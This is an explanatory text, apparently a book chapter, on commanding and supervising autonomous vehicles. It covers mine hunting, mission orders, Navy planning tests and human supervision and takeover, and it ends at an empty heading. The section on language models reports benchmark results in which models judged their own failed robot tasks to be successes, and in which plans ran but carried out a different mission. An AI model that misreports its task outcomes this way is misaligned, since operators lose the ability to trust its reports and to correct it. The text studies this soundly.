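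Suppose a vehicle has a waypoint due north, and a rock lies in the way. To keep the example simple, the vehicle's speed and depth are fixed, and it can choose from only five headings. The scores, out of 100, are invented.

| Heading | Waypoint score | Avoidance score | Total, equal weights | Total, waypoint weight tripled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300° (far left) | 30 | 100 | 130 | 190 |
| 330° (slightly left) | 65 | 90 | **155** | 285 |
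| 000° (straight ahead) | 100 | 0 | 100 | **300** |
| 030° (slightly right) | 65 | 70 | 135 | 265 |
| 060° (far right) | 30 | 100 | 130 | 190 |

With equal weights, the vehicle turns slightly left. It has slightly less clearance (90 instead of 100) but makes much better progress than it would on either of the headings that score highest for avoidance. If only the avoidance behaviour counted, the vehicle would turn 60 degrees off its route.

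The last column shows the effect of badly chosen weights. Tripling the waypoint's weight makes straight ahead the best choice, so the vehicle heads for the rock. The software works correctly in both cases. Whoever chooses the weights therefore controls much of what the vehicle does, but probably has less feel for the consequences than a pilot does.

A real helm has far more combinations to compare. For example, 360 headings, 20 speeds and 50 depths would give 360,000. To search them quickly, the IvP software builds each behaviour's scores out of flat or evenly sloping pieces, so it can rule out many combinations at once.

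### Talking to a vehicle on its way

During the mission, the vehicle and the ship exchange very short messages. A status message gives the vehicle's position, heading, speed and state of health, and a contact report gives the position of something the vehicle has detected. Schneider's software saves space by fixing the range of every number in advance. A depth between 0 and 100 metres, in whole metres, then needs 7 bits instead of the usual 32. To save more space, the ship and the vehicle can both run the same simple prediction of the vehicle's path, so the vehicle only has to send the difference between the prediction and its own estimate.

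There is still more to send than the link can carry. Schneider's software therefore gives each type of message a priority that grows while the message waits:

priority = importance × (time since the last message of this type ÷ useful lifetime)

Suppose contact reports have an importance of 4 and status messages an importance of 1, both have a useful lifetime of 60 seconds, and the vehicle may transmit every 20 seconds. If it has a new contact to report each time, the contact report's priority is 4 × 20 ÷ 60, or about 1.3. The status message's priority reaches the same value after 80 seconds, and the vehicle sends it soon afterwards. Without this rule, a vehicle that kept detecting new contacts would never report its own condition.

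The operator can also change the mission by sending messages to the vehicle. The operator fills in a form on the ship, the software packs it into a short message, and the modem sends it. The vehicle's modem acknowledges the message, and the autonomy computer unpacks it and passes it to the helm. In Benjamin's system, an operator can change any setting of a behaviour during the run, such as the speed or the list of waypoints. To abort the training mission, the operator would only need to send a message that turns RETURN on, which ends the survey and brings the vehicle home. Older commercial systems had a fixed set of messages, and the operator could redirect the vehicle only if the original mission script allowed it.

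In a 2008 trial off Italy, two robotic kayaks followed an underwater vehicle at a distance of 100 metres and relayed its messages to the ship by radio. The sound signals between the vehicle and the kayaks travelled only a short, fairly steep path, which reduces problems with echoes.

### What the operator doesn't know

Between messages, the operator works from the vehicle's last reported position and a plan. An acknowledgement shows that an order arrived, but not that the vehicle carried it out. If no acknowledgement comes, either the order or the reply may have been lost. A long silence could mean that the vehicle has broken down, or only that a warm layer of water is interfering with the signal.

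The reported position may also be wrong. Without GPS, a vehicle estimates its position from its heading, speed and time travelled, and errors add up. A steady, unmeasured current of a tenth of a metre per second would put the estimate off by 360 metres after an hour. Some vehicles measure their speed over the seabed with sonar, or take bearings from sound beacons that the crew placed beforehand.

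During a mission, people on the ship know least about what the vehicle has found. According to Hydro International, the link can carry status, position, simple measurements and results that the vehicle has already worked out, such as "possible mine here". It can't carry the sonar images, so nobody on the ship can check those results until the vehicle is back.

Hydro International reports that opponents of autonomy think a vehicle nobody can supervise should stick to a fixed plan. Hydro International itself argues that the vehicle needs to interpret its own data and act on it, perhaps with a human who can veto its decisions. *Adaptable Underwater Networks* is more cautious, noting that processing sonar data on board greatly reduces what the vehicle has to send but uses power, and that operators have to accept that the recognition software will sometimes be wrong. For a survey, the fixed plan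 seems good enough, since a missed patch of seabed can be covered on another dive. The case for adapting is stronger when the target moves or the information quickly goes out of date.

After recovery, the crew copies the data off the vehicle and judges the mission. They can compare the recorded track with the planned one, look for gaps in coverage and go through the sonar images. MOOS also records the messages between the vehicle's programs, and engineers can replay them to find out why the vehicle turned when it did. The crew makes corrections between dives, hours apart, when they write the next mission.

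### Umm Qasr, 2003

Mine hunting suits command by mission because most of it is slow, regular searching. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the US Navy used REMUS to search the channel to the port of Umm Qasr. UNIDIR calls this the first use of autonomous underwater vehicles in mine warfare.

The Office of Naval Research's *Men, Mammals, and Machines* (2003) describes the mine search. Sailors used a laptop to program REMUS, which weighed about 80 pounds (36 kilograms). The vehicle went up and down the channel with a side-scan sonar, which images the seabed on both sides, and returned with the data. After processing the images, the team sent trained dolphins to inspect the suspicious objects. Navy and Marine Corps divers dealt with those that turned out to be mines.

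REMUS didn't choose what to destroy or identify which objects were mines. Christopher von Alt, who led the team that developed it, said dolphins were better at telling natural objects from man-made ones.

The team found and destroyed several mines, and ships brought in nearly 250 tons of food and other supplies. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution quotes Navy officials as saying that each REMUS could do the work of 12 to 16 divers. Woods Hole and the Office of Naval Research both had a stake in REMUS, and the Office's account includes no figures for missed mines or false alarms. Von Alt also called the hard, sandy seabed perfect for the vehicle. Mines are much harder to pick out among rocks or under mud.

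The Navy was convinced enough to continue. According to *REMUS and Mine Countermeasures*, the vehicle became the Navy's Mk 18 Swordfish, and a larger version became the Kingfish. In 2010 the Office of Naval Research started work on sonars for the Kingfish to detect buried mines and reduce false alarms.

### The Strait of Hormuz, 2026

The same division of work was still in use 23 years later. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, Iran said it had mined the Strait of Hormuz. *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report on the four-month clearance. Uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. Then either divers swam to the suspected mines and attached explosive charges, or a robotic craft destroyed the mines.

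It is hard to say how well this worked. The International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, spoke of about 80 mines in the main shipping lanes, but the report mentions only one confirmed sighting. Shipping executives were confident that the southern part of the strait was clear and less sure about the rest.

Britain prepared a similar mixture of vehicles. In June 2026, gCaptain's *Royal Navy Deploys New Mine-Hunting Drone as 15-Nation Hormuz Coalition Takes Shape* reported that a support ship was carrying autonomous mine-hunting systems to the region, together with a remotely operated vehicle for disposal. This vehicle attaches an explosive charge to a mine, and a separate system detonates it from a safe distance. Although the ship carried both kinds of vehicle, the navy chose the one with a human pilot to attach explosives. That job is short and close to the operators, and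 a mistake could be serious, which justifies the added difficulty of using a cable or link.

Vesti.bg's *Невидимата война в Ормузкия проток* (2026), a Bulgarian account of a BBC report, describes a newer system in which uncrewed boats tow a sonar about 5 metres long and software searches the resulting three-dimensional image for mines. Shifts of about 20 operators run the system from shore, while a traditional mine-clearing ship has a crew of about 80. People still wait for the drone to return to base before the data is analysed, but Steve Prest, who introduced uncrewed mine hunting in the Royal Navy, expects AI to examine it in real time in future.

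Vehicles on longer missions can also go missing for longer. In September 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had captured an American Dive-LD at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. According to Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the Dive-LD is 5.8 metres long, costs about $2.5 million and can work for up to 10 days without returning to base. The Pentagon didn't confirm the capture. It said an underwater drone surveying the area had malfunctioned more than a day earlier, and that the drone was an older model with no classified sonar or sensitive data. The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) also identified the vehicle as a Dive-LD, based on its shape and the lettering on its hull in Iranian footage.

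Analysts cited by Vesti.bg considered the loss minor compared with the capture of sailors, and said operators can erase such a vehicle's disks remotely. Remote erasure presumably works only while the vehicle is at the surface and has a working radio that its captors haven't disconnected.

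## What a mission order contains

A seabed survey needs only a short list of instructions, but other jobs depend more on what happens during the mission. An aircraft searching for a sailor who has fallen overboard needs instructions for what to do if it finds the sailor, if it does not, and if it later loses sight of the sailor. The mission order consists of all these tasks, conditions and constraints.

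### The parts of an order

The table breaks down an order for such a search. The figures are invented.

| Part | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What counts as success | Find the sailor and keep them in view until a boat picks them up |
| Area | Where the vehicle may go | Within 5 kilometres of the last known position |
| Time | Start, deadline and limits on each task | Search for at most 40 minutes |
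| Permitted actions | What the vehicle may do without asking | Film, drop a marker, relay radio messages |
| Prohibitions | Limits that hold whatever the goal | Stay at least 50 metres from the rescue boat |
| Human permission | Actions that must wait for approval | Leave the sailor to look at something else |
| Lost-link behaviour | What to do when communication fails | Carry on for 10 minutes, then return to the ship |
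| End states | How and where the mission can finish | Back at the ship, or down in the water with a beacon on |

The parts of a mission order can contradict each other. Suppose the link fails while the aircraft is circling the sailor. The goal requires it to stay, but the lost-link rule requires it to leave after 10 minutes. A human crew with enough fuel would almost certainly stay. The aircraft will follow whichever instruction the planner ranked higher, and a planner who didn't notice the conflict may have left the ranking to a software default.

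### Three levels, like a ship's crew

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, have worked since the early 1990s on orders that both a person and a vehicle can follow. Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013), in *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, describe the school's software design, the Rational Behavior Model. It divides a vehicle's control into three levels, each with a counterpart in a submarine's crew:

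- The Execution Level does the work of the enlisted crew, who move the rudder and diving planes and set the engine speed.
- The Tactical Level does the work of the officers on watch. It follows waypoints, avoids obstacles, plans searches and keeps track of the vehicle's surroundings.
- The Strategic Level does the work of the commanding officer, which is to choose the next goal.

A mission order determines which goal comes next, depending on whether the vehicle achieved its current goal, failed, or couldn't continue without violating a constraint. The Strategic Level receives only this outcome from the level below. It has no map or clock and does no arithmetic. The designers kept it this simple so that a person could check all of it.

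The separate ending for constraints is useful because breaking off a task differs from failing at it. A search aircraft that covers its whole area and finds nobody has failed, but if it has to leave because a helicopter arrives, the sailor may still be there. However, in *Rational Behavior Model (RBM) and Human-Robot Ethical Constraints Using Mission Execution Ontology*, Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2017) allow this ending to mean that continuing might be unethical, that the phase might have run out of time, or that the vehicle might be unable to tell whether it succeeded. One signal for all of these seems too coarse, because the order can attach only one next step to it, while a timeout may call for another search and an ethical problem may call for stopping.

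When a vehicle reaches a legal or ethical limit, the 2013 design lets it either abandon the mission and return or refer the decision to its human commanders. Brutzman and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed submarine following an enemy submarine that escapes into a marine preserve where such vessels may not go. A human captain in that position might also ask for instructions.

Planners write the goals in the Autonomous Vehicle Command Language, a structured text format with a small fixed vocabulary of tasks such as search, rendezvous, patrol and send. Non-programmers can read it, and the vehicle's software can carry it out. For example, a goal might be to search a rectangle of 500 by 3,000 metres with an 80% chance of detecting what is there. The Tactical Level works out the route. If the vehicle moves at 2 metres per second and its sonar reliably covers a strip 100 metres wide, it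 searches 200 square metres per second. Covering 80% of the 1.5 million square metres then takes at least 100 minutes. The vehicle could not fulfil an order that also set a 90-minute limit, and it is better to discover that before launch.

### Sailor overboard

*Ethical Control Mission Diagrams* (Brutzman and McGhee, 2019) contains diagrams of several complete orders. One is for an uncrewed aircraft or boat that helps a ship's crew when a sailor falls overboard. It has eight phases, and the last three are end states. The phases in the table come from the paper, and the branches are one workable way to join them. The third kind of ending is labeled "Exception" in the diagrams.

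| Phase | After success | After failure | After an exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Launch | 2 | 7 | 8 |
| 2. Go directly to the sailor's best known position | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 3. Search for the sailor and mark the position | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| 4. Track the sailor until safe, without hindering the rescue | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| 5. Go to the recovery point | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| 6. Halt and prepare for recovery | End: success | | |
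| 7. Halt and switch on a recovery beacon | End: failure | | |
| 8. Halt and await further orders | End: exception | | |

If all goes well, the vehicle goes through phases 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6. But a sailor drifting at half a metre per second will be 300 metres away after 10 minutes, so phase 2 can easily fail even if the reported position was right. If it does, the vehicle searches in phase 3 before it starts tracking.

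A planner can count every possible course of this mission by working backwards. Phase 5 can finish in 3 ways. Phase 4 leads to phase 5 or to one of two halts, which makes 5 ways. Phase 3 leads to phase 4 (5 ways), phase 5 (3 ways) or a halt, which makes 9. By the same reasoning, there are 15 ways from phase 2 and 17 from phase 1. Before launch, a person can test all 17 by playing the vehicle and answering "success", "failure" or "exception" after each goal. Brutzman and colleagues recommend testing orders exhaustively this way before translating them for the machine.

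This kind of testing requires a finite number of possible courses, so the school's design forbids loops at the top level. A branch from phase 4 back to phase 3 would let a vehicle that loses sight of the sailor search again, but it would also let the vehicle alternate between the two phases indefinitely. In a related mission to track a lifeboat, people can send the vehicle back to an earlier task with a new order. In the table's mission, a vehicle that loses the sailor halts and waits for such an order, which is a poor response if the link is down and the sailor is drowning. The planner could add a second search as a separate phase, and then a third, but each adds courses to check.

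According to the legend of the lifeboat diagram, if an order gives no branch for failure, the vehicle takes the branch for success. This default is convenient when the next step is the same either way, as when the vehicle takes a photograph on its way somewhere else. But if the planner forgets to say what happens when the search in phase 3 fails, the default sends the vehicle to phase 4, where it has to track a sailor it hasn't found.

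If the tracking software detects that it has nothing to follow, phase 4 fails, and the vehicle halts at sea instead of going to its recovery point. If the tracking software mistakes a floating crate for the sailor, the vehicle follows the crate, even though the mission software has followed its instructions correctly. The ship would then receive reports that the vehicle is tracking the sailor, and might send the rescue boat to the wrong place.

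### Checks before launch

The school has also developed software that checks an order for completeness. It uses an ontology, which is a formal description of the kinds of things in a field and the relations allowed between them. The one Brutzman and colleagues describe relates a mission's goals and constraints to what a particular vehicle can do. Its rules require exactly one starting goal, a route from there to every other goal, and no goal that follows itself. They also rule out a mission if the vehicle can't perform one of the goals or can't detect that it is about to violate a constraint.

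This kind of check wouldn't catch the missing branch in phase 3. With the default filled in, the vehicle can still reach every phase, so the order looks well formed. If the planner had instead left out the failure branch of phase 2, nothing would lead to the search in phase 3, and the software would report an unreachable goal. A person checking the courses by hand would probably notice both mistakes, because "the search failed, so track the sailor" makes no sense to anyone who knows the mission's purpose. Requiring an explicit branch for every ending would prevent the omission, but a planner could still enter the wrong branch.

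The check on constraints matters because a prohibition is useless if the vehicle can't tell when it applies. One of the school's example missions requires an underwater vehicle to stay at least 1,000 metres from surface vessels, and a separate constraint requires it to be able to detect them at 5,000 metres. If a ship heads straight for the vehicle at 20 knots, the vehicle has about six and a half minutes to get out of the way before the ship closes from 5,000 metres to 1,000.

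Behind these checks are three requirements that an order has to meet before the school's researchers think a person can reasonably take responsibility for it:

1. The operator understands the order, and knows how the mission will move from task to task in all foreseeable circumstances.
2. Nothing changes the order's meaning between the operator's approval and the vehicle's action. This includes any translation into the vehicle's own commands.
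3. The order consists entirely of tasks that people have good reason to trust the vehicle to do, and the vehicle can recognise when it can't complete one.

Exhaustively testing the 17 courses shows what the vehicle will do after a failed search, but not whether it will search well or recognise that it has failed. A search pattern contains loops and depends on the surroundings, so nobody can test every version of it. The school sets a time limit so that an endless search counts as a failure, which the order already covers.

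### What a human subordinate would add

Mission-level command of a machine sounds like mission command, the military doctrine in which commanders tell human subordinates what to achieve and why, but let them choose the method. Western armies took the idea largely from 19th-century Prussia. In the US Army's version, the commander's intent covers the operation's purpose, the key tasks and the conditions that should exist at the end. The Army expects subordinates to depart from their orders when the orders no longer serve that purpose.

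A mission order to a machine also leaves the method at least partly open. The search goal with its 80% chance of detection, for example, doesn't specify a route. But the order has to spell out a great deal that a commander could leave out when writing for people.

People also supply the purpose that an order leaves unstated. Suppose two sailors have fallen overboard and the ship's crew knows of only one. The vehicle finds the first, follows that sailor until the rescue and then goes to its recovery point. If its camera also picked up the second sailor, nothing in the eight phases would make it respond. A boat's crew would look after both without being told, because they know the search is meant to save lives.

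Soldiers can also refuse an order. They have a legal duty to disobey one that is clearly unlawful, and they may hesitate over a lawful one that looks like a mistake. Brutzman and McGhee describe a case where attackers attach radio decoys to a hospital ship so that it gives off the signals of a threat. In the first version of the order, defensive robots respond to any signal above a set strength, so they attack the ship. In the second, they must first classify the ship as friend, foe, neutral or unknown, and then ask a person to confirm the attack. A gun crew who could see a white ship with red crosses would probably hold their fire without being told, but the robots stop only because the planner included those two steps. Whether such steps amount to human control over the use of force is a separate question.

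A human crew can also use judgement when the plan no longer fits. If the ship's own boat won't start and a fishing boat is nearby, the crew would try to attract its attention. The sailor-overboard order has an exception branch for unexpected problems, but in that branch the vehicle only halts and waits. This is often the right choice for a machine, since a vehicle that improvises badly can do more harm than one that stops.

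Human subordinates also misread their commander's intent, and some take the initiative when they shouldn't. Armies reduce this risk with shared training and by asking subordinates to explain their plan back to the commander before they start. Going through an order's branches or running it in a simulator serves a similar purpose for a machine. Unlike a person, a machine also doesn't become less thorough after hours of searching.

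### The Navy's test and the question of intent

On 10 September 2026, the US Navy tested software that passes plans written by people to an autonomous aircraft. According to *Navy Tests Mission Planning for Autonomous Aircraft* (Ryan, 2026), planners used the Navy's existing planning system to set each aircraft's role, timing, authorities and limitations. New software called Collaborative Autonomy Mission Planning (CAMP) then translated these into a format the aircraft could use. An MQ-20 Avenger, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics, stood in for the Navy's future autonomous aircraft at a test range in California. Ceder (2026) reports that the team specified in its plan what the aircraft should do and when, then watched it carry out the instructions.

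The Navy wants CAMP to work with many kinds of aircraft, so that planners don't have to rewrite a plan for each one. It also plans to make orders more detailed. *US Navy taps GA-ASI for next-gen CAMP project* (Naval Today, April 2026) lists rules of engagement and "AI decision thresholds" among the settings the project would let people configure. Rules of engagement set out when forces may use weapons. The thresholds presumably determine how certain the software must be before it acts.

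CAMP depends on the kind of translation that worries the Naval Postgraduate School's researchers. The planner approves one version of the order and the aircraft carries out another, so someone has to show that the two always mean the same thing. A single successful flight is weak evidence of that. One shared translator for all aircraft would at least be easier to test thoroughly than a separate one for each.

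General Atomics makes a much bigger claim for the same test. In its press release, published by Seapower Magazine as *GA-ASI, U.S. Navy to Demonstrate Collaborative Autonomous Mission Planning for Simulated Battle* (2026), the company says its software understood the commander's intent and used its own judgement to adapt the plan. The argument is that the software received the mission's objectives, constraints and information about threats, not just a route. It could then change the plan as the simulated battle developed without planners having to foresee each change, which is much of what a commander wants from a subordinate.

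The objection is that the aircraft still received a specification, only a fuller one. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School insist that robots do what people tell them, which may differ from what people meant. Software can weigh one stated objective against another, but it cannot detect when the objectives no longer serve their purpose. Stating the purpose only adds another objective, which may also be incomplete.

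The difference between the two views matters when an order's wording conflicts with its purpose. Suppose an aircraft has orders to guard the northern side of a convoy, and the convoy turns south. A human pilot would follow it. The software would also follow if the planner had defined the area relative to the convoy, but if the planner had used map coordinates, it would stay behind and guard empty sea. In the first case, the software follows the convoy because of the planner's foresight. To show that software understands intent, General Atomics would need cases where the software received the poorly written order and still did the right thing. The press release describes replanning in general terms, which supports the more modest claim that the software can pursue stated objectives flexibly within stated limits.

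### Orders in plain language

Large language models make the strict form of the objection harder to defend, because they do fill in details that nobody stated. When someone types "search this field and follow any vehicle you find", the model writes a program for the drone, often with sensible assumptions about what the order left out. Researchers can measure how often those assumptions are right.

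Astu, Rabha and Simmhan (2026), in *AeroEval*, had o3-mini, a small language model that OpenAI released in early 2025, write programs for five types of drone mission that combined flying with interpreting sensor data. They ran each type ten times in a simulator, and only 17 of the 50 runs succeeded when the model had a single attempt. Some failures are hard to spot in a program that otherwise looks fine. A drone may fly straight through an obstacle, survey a field in the wrong direction or leave part of it uncovered. It may also detect its target but never switch from searching to tracking, the step from phase 3 to phase 4 in the sailor-overboard mission.

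AeroEval adds checks in stages. Ordinary software first looks for programming errors and for commands that don't exist on the drone. A language model then compares the program with the instruction, and might notice, for example, that a delivery drone never returns to its depot. Next, the program runs in a simulator, and a language model compares the simulated flight with the instruction and a description of the surroundings. If a check fails, the model that wrote the program gets an explanation and tries again, up to three times. After that, the system refers the mission to a person. With all the checks, 88% of the 50 runs succeeded, compared with 44% with only the program checks and 56% with only the flight checks, so each kind catches mistakes that the other misses.

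By default, the same model writes and checks the program, so if it misunderstands an instruction when writing, it may do so again when checking. Models stronger than o3-mini would probably do better on the first attempt.

A second group tested whether language models can identify what a vehicle can't do. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Shared Autonomy in AUV Operations*, Ellis, Tran and colleagues (2026) asked three small models whether a simulated underwater vehicle could inspect a structure and test its anodes, the metal blocks that protect steel from corrosion. Testing the anodes requires a robotic arm, so the right answer for a vehicle without one was that it could do part of the job. The group tested the models with and without a list of each task's requirements, which came from an ontology much like the Naval Postgraduate School's.

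| Test | Model | Correct without the added help | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astu and colleagues: drone missions, 50 runs, with staged checks as the help | o3-mini | 34% | 88% |
| Ellis and colleagues: vehicle without an arm, 5 runs each, with a list of requirements as the help | GPT-OSS | 40% | 100% |
| | Llama3 | 40% | 80% |
| | Qwen2.5 | 0% | 20% |

Without the list, the models often said that the vehicle could do the whole job. Even when they correctly said that it could do only part, they named the wrong missing component. But when the vehicle had everything it needed for the whole job, two models did worse with the list. Llama3 dropped from five correct runs out of five to three, and Qwen2.5 from three to one. Five runs per model are too few for exact percentages. The models also had trouble planning the harder task. GPT-OSS, the best of the three, produced a workable plan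 every time for a simple inspection but only 40% of the time for an anode test.

A success rate that counts only whether a plan runs can miss the errors that matter most for an order. In *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026), a system built on GPT-5 produced workable controls for 91.4% of its missions, but only 87.9% did what the instruction asked. The paper calls the gap small, but it means that about one in 26 of the working controls carried out a different mission than the person had described. An operator knows when a plan fails to run, but may not notice that a plan does the wrong thing until the vehicle is under way. The survey *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026) lists other ways a model can produce a wrong plan: it may invent a constraint, misread a description of a map, or ignore a limit on battery or weather.

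The branches of an order depend on whether each task has succeeded, and language models can also be wrong about that. *From Language to Action* (2026) compared models' conclusions about a simulated robot's tasks with what had happened. Claude 4 Sonnet completed every trial, though it took 30 to 150 seconds to respond to each request. Every other model mistook some of its failures for successes, and DeepSeek V3.1 mistook all of them. With a model like that running phase 3, the sailor-overboard mission would go wrong even if the planner had filled in every branch correctly.

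Several designs therefore let a language model write the order but not enforce it. In *PEACE* (2026), the model turns an instruction into an ordered list of actions, and separate software checks every movement against safety constraints before the drone makes it. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that language models can help people state their intent and review evidence, but should have no part in automating consequential safety decisions. Their company, MSBAI, builds a system on this principle, so they have an interest in the conclusion. The measured errors still support it for the models tested so far.

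Separate checks enforce only the limits that someone has written down, so a drone can obey every height limit and no-fly zone and still search the wrong field. To catch such mistakes, these systems still rely on the person who gave the instruction. Ellis and colleagues let the operator revise the plan before the mission and approve or edit each action during it. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* recommends that tests also measure how much this approval burdens operators, since someone who has to approve a long list of plausible steps may not read each one closely.

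## The supervisor's work: planning, monitoring and stepping in

Writing the mission order is the first of several jobs left to people when a vehicle steers itself. Someone may also have to watch the vehicle, answer its questions, deal with accidents and keep it in working order. Koopman's *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* divides this work into six roles. A person can fill any of them beside the vehicle or over a data link. Some of the examples in the table are Koopman's.

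| Role | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Runs at least one control loop continuously | Steers a Predator by hand |
| Supervisor | Watches the vehicle and steps in when necessary, whether or not it asks | Stops an uncrewed boat that is about to hit a buoy |
| Decision-maker | Answers a question or approves an action when the vehicle asks | Tells a driverless car whether a traffic light is red |
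| Responder | Deals with an incident outside normal operation | Calls an ambulance after a collision |
| Standby | Waits, ready to take on another role | Sits in a pool of remote assistants |
| Maintainer | Charges, cleans, calibrates and repairs | Replaces a faulty sonar between dives |

Koopman's list does not include a planner, probably because its main example is the robotaxi, whose passengers choose the destination. Military and underwater vehicles need someone to write the mission order. The REMUS team at Umm Qasr had planners and maintainers, but nobody could supervise the vehicle while it was underwater.

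A supervisor has to notice problems without being told, whereas a decision-maker can ignore the vehicle until it requests help. Waiting for a request works only if the vehicle's software detects the problem. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) lists four ways an emergency on an autonomous ship can go. In three of them, the ship's system detects the problem, and the operator approves its solution, rejects it, or has to find one because the system offers none. In the fourth, only the operator detects the problem. A ship with decision-makers but no supervisor has no protection in that case.

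### How closely someone has to watch

A workshop report on uncrewed boats from ACT, the Alliance for Coastal Technologies, defines three levels of supervision:

- **Attended:** people watch the boat continuously, ready to act. Remote piloting is always attended.
- **Monitored:** the operator does other work, checks the boat at regular intervals and relies partly on its alarms. The operator can still pilot it remotely if necessary, and perhaps reach it.
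- **Independent:** the operator reviews the boat's status from time to time and relies largely on alarms. The link may be too poor for remote piloting, and the boat too far away for anyone to reach in time.

How closely people watch a boat is separate from how much it can do by itself. An owner might have the same boat attended in a busy harbour and monitored in open water, depending on how much risk is acceptable.

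The data link limits the choice, though. By ACT's definition, an operator can attend a vehicle only if it constantly sends status data. A submerged vehicle that reports every few hours doesn't qualify as monitored either, because nobody can pilot it remotely. It is operating independently, even if people are at the console.

### Choosing and training people who don't steer

In *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, Cook and Smallman (2013) write that an operator who becomes a supervisor watches a mission's goals, tasks and status instead of the vehicle and its sensors. They interviewed 27 specialists in uncrewed systems and concluded that existing displays didn't meet even operators' current needs. A pilot needs to see airspeed and the angle of the wings, but a supervisor is more likely to need to know whether the aircraft can finish its search before it runs low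 on fuel, which a copy of a cockpit display doesn't show.

Whom to hire as a supervisor is less obvious when nobody has to fly or steer. In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024) compared video gamers with trained ship navigators. The 32 participants supervised simulated vessels and stepped in when something went wrong. Both groups had useful skills, and neither did better overall. This is decent evidence that a supervisor can learn to handle a short emergency without years at sea. The study is weaker evidence about slower judgements, such as whether to send a vessel out in worsening weather.

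Man and Persson, who study plans to run electric car ferries from control centres on shore, describe the same move from direct control to supervision. They say operators will need, among other things, awareness of the situation and a suitable degree of trust in the automation. Ship-handling experience may help with both, even if the operator never steers the ferry directly.

Companies that run driverless vehicles already recruit for such jobs. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, told the US senator Edward Markey that it had retrained some of its former truck drivers as remote assistants. Tesla wrote to Markey that it looked for people with experience of ride-hailing or similar work. According to Waymo's letter, candidates for its robotaxi service take tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. They must then pass a separate certification for each type of request they will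 handle, and they recertify every six months.

Remote assistants don't steer, but they need to know the rules of the road because many of the questions they get are about traffic lights and road closures. About half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold a Philippine driving licence. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, objects that a Philippine licence is no substitute for an American one. Waymo replies that it trains these assistants in local road rules, and no federal standard settles the matter.

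### Why monitoring is hard

People are bad at watching for rare events. In 1940s experiments prompted by radar operators who missed submarines, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and report its occasional double steps. They missed noticeably more of these after the first half hour.

Veitch and colleagues found a weaker effect. Their participants watched the vessels for either 5 or 30 minutes before the emergency. The length of the wait affected how bored they were but made little difference to how well they stepped in. However, half an hour is much shorter than a working shift, and the participants knew they were in an experiment where something would presumably happen.

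Even an alert supervisor can lose track of what the vehicle is doing. A remote pilot knows the speed, the heading and the reason for the last turn because they chose them, but a supervisor has to work these out from a display. In the sailor-overboard mission, for example, the aircraft circles both when searching and when tracking, so its movement alone doesn't show whether it has found anyone.

Over-reliance is harder to prevent, because trusting a reliable machine is usually sensible. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong and a supervisor reviews 50 a day, a wrong one appears about once every 20 working days. A supervisor who agreed with every recommendation without looking would be right about 999 times in 1,000.

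Supervisors also lose manual skill, because they get little practice when the vehicle does all the routine steering. They take over only when the automation can't handle the situation, which is likely to be when steering is most difficult. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". Simulator training helps, but only with emergencies that its designers anticipated.

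Cook and Smallman point out that adding more software to watch the vehicle and warn the supervisor gives the supervisor another system to monitor. The software is probably still worth adding when its warnings are reliable, but the supervisor then has to judge both the vehicle and the warning.

### How long it takes to take over

Most of the research on handing control back to a person concerns cars that drive themselves but sometimes ask the driver to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on the subject. It defines takeover time as the interval between the car's request and the driver's first deliberate movement of the wheel or brake. It cites an earlier analysis of 520 cases in which takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

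The situation on the road can affect takeover time more than what the driver was doing. In one experiment in the review, by Körber and colleagues in 2016, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.2 seconds in either. Drivers in dense traffic presumably needed the extra second to work out where the other cars were.

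Some responses take much longer than these averages, so a warning that is long enough for the average driver will be too short for many others. A typical experiment gives drivers little extra time. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), drivers in a simulator at Delft University of Technology were doing a memory task when the car asked them to take over, 7 seconds before it would reach a crash ahead.

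Longer warnings help only up to a point. Liang and colleagues report that drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They propose that the car predict how long the driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. That seems sensible, but the prediction will probably be least reliable in unusual situations.

A driver who has begun to turn the wheel may not yet understand what is happening, and takeover times are much longer when researchers count understanding too. Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 ship's captains how long they needed to reach the bridge and grasp the situation after a junior officer called them. To the captain, a ship run by the watch officer is a bit like an autonomous one. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and the longest was 10. At 18 knots, a ship travels about 1.6 kilometres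 in 2.9 minutes.

The captains answered from memory, and their times include the walk to the bridge, so a remote supervisor already at a console should be faster. But the captains' experience made no difference to the times they gave, so hiring veterans may not shorten the supervisor's times.

Veitch and colleagues tested people who were already at their consoles. Each participant dealt with two emergencies. In one, the automation detected the problem and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to notice the problem and take over. The experiment varied how much time they had (20 or 60 seconds), how many vessels they supervised (one or three), and whether software helped them decide. Participants did worse with 20 seconds, with three vessels and without the software.

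### Whether a veto is real

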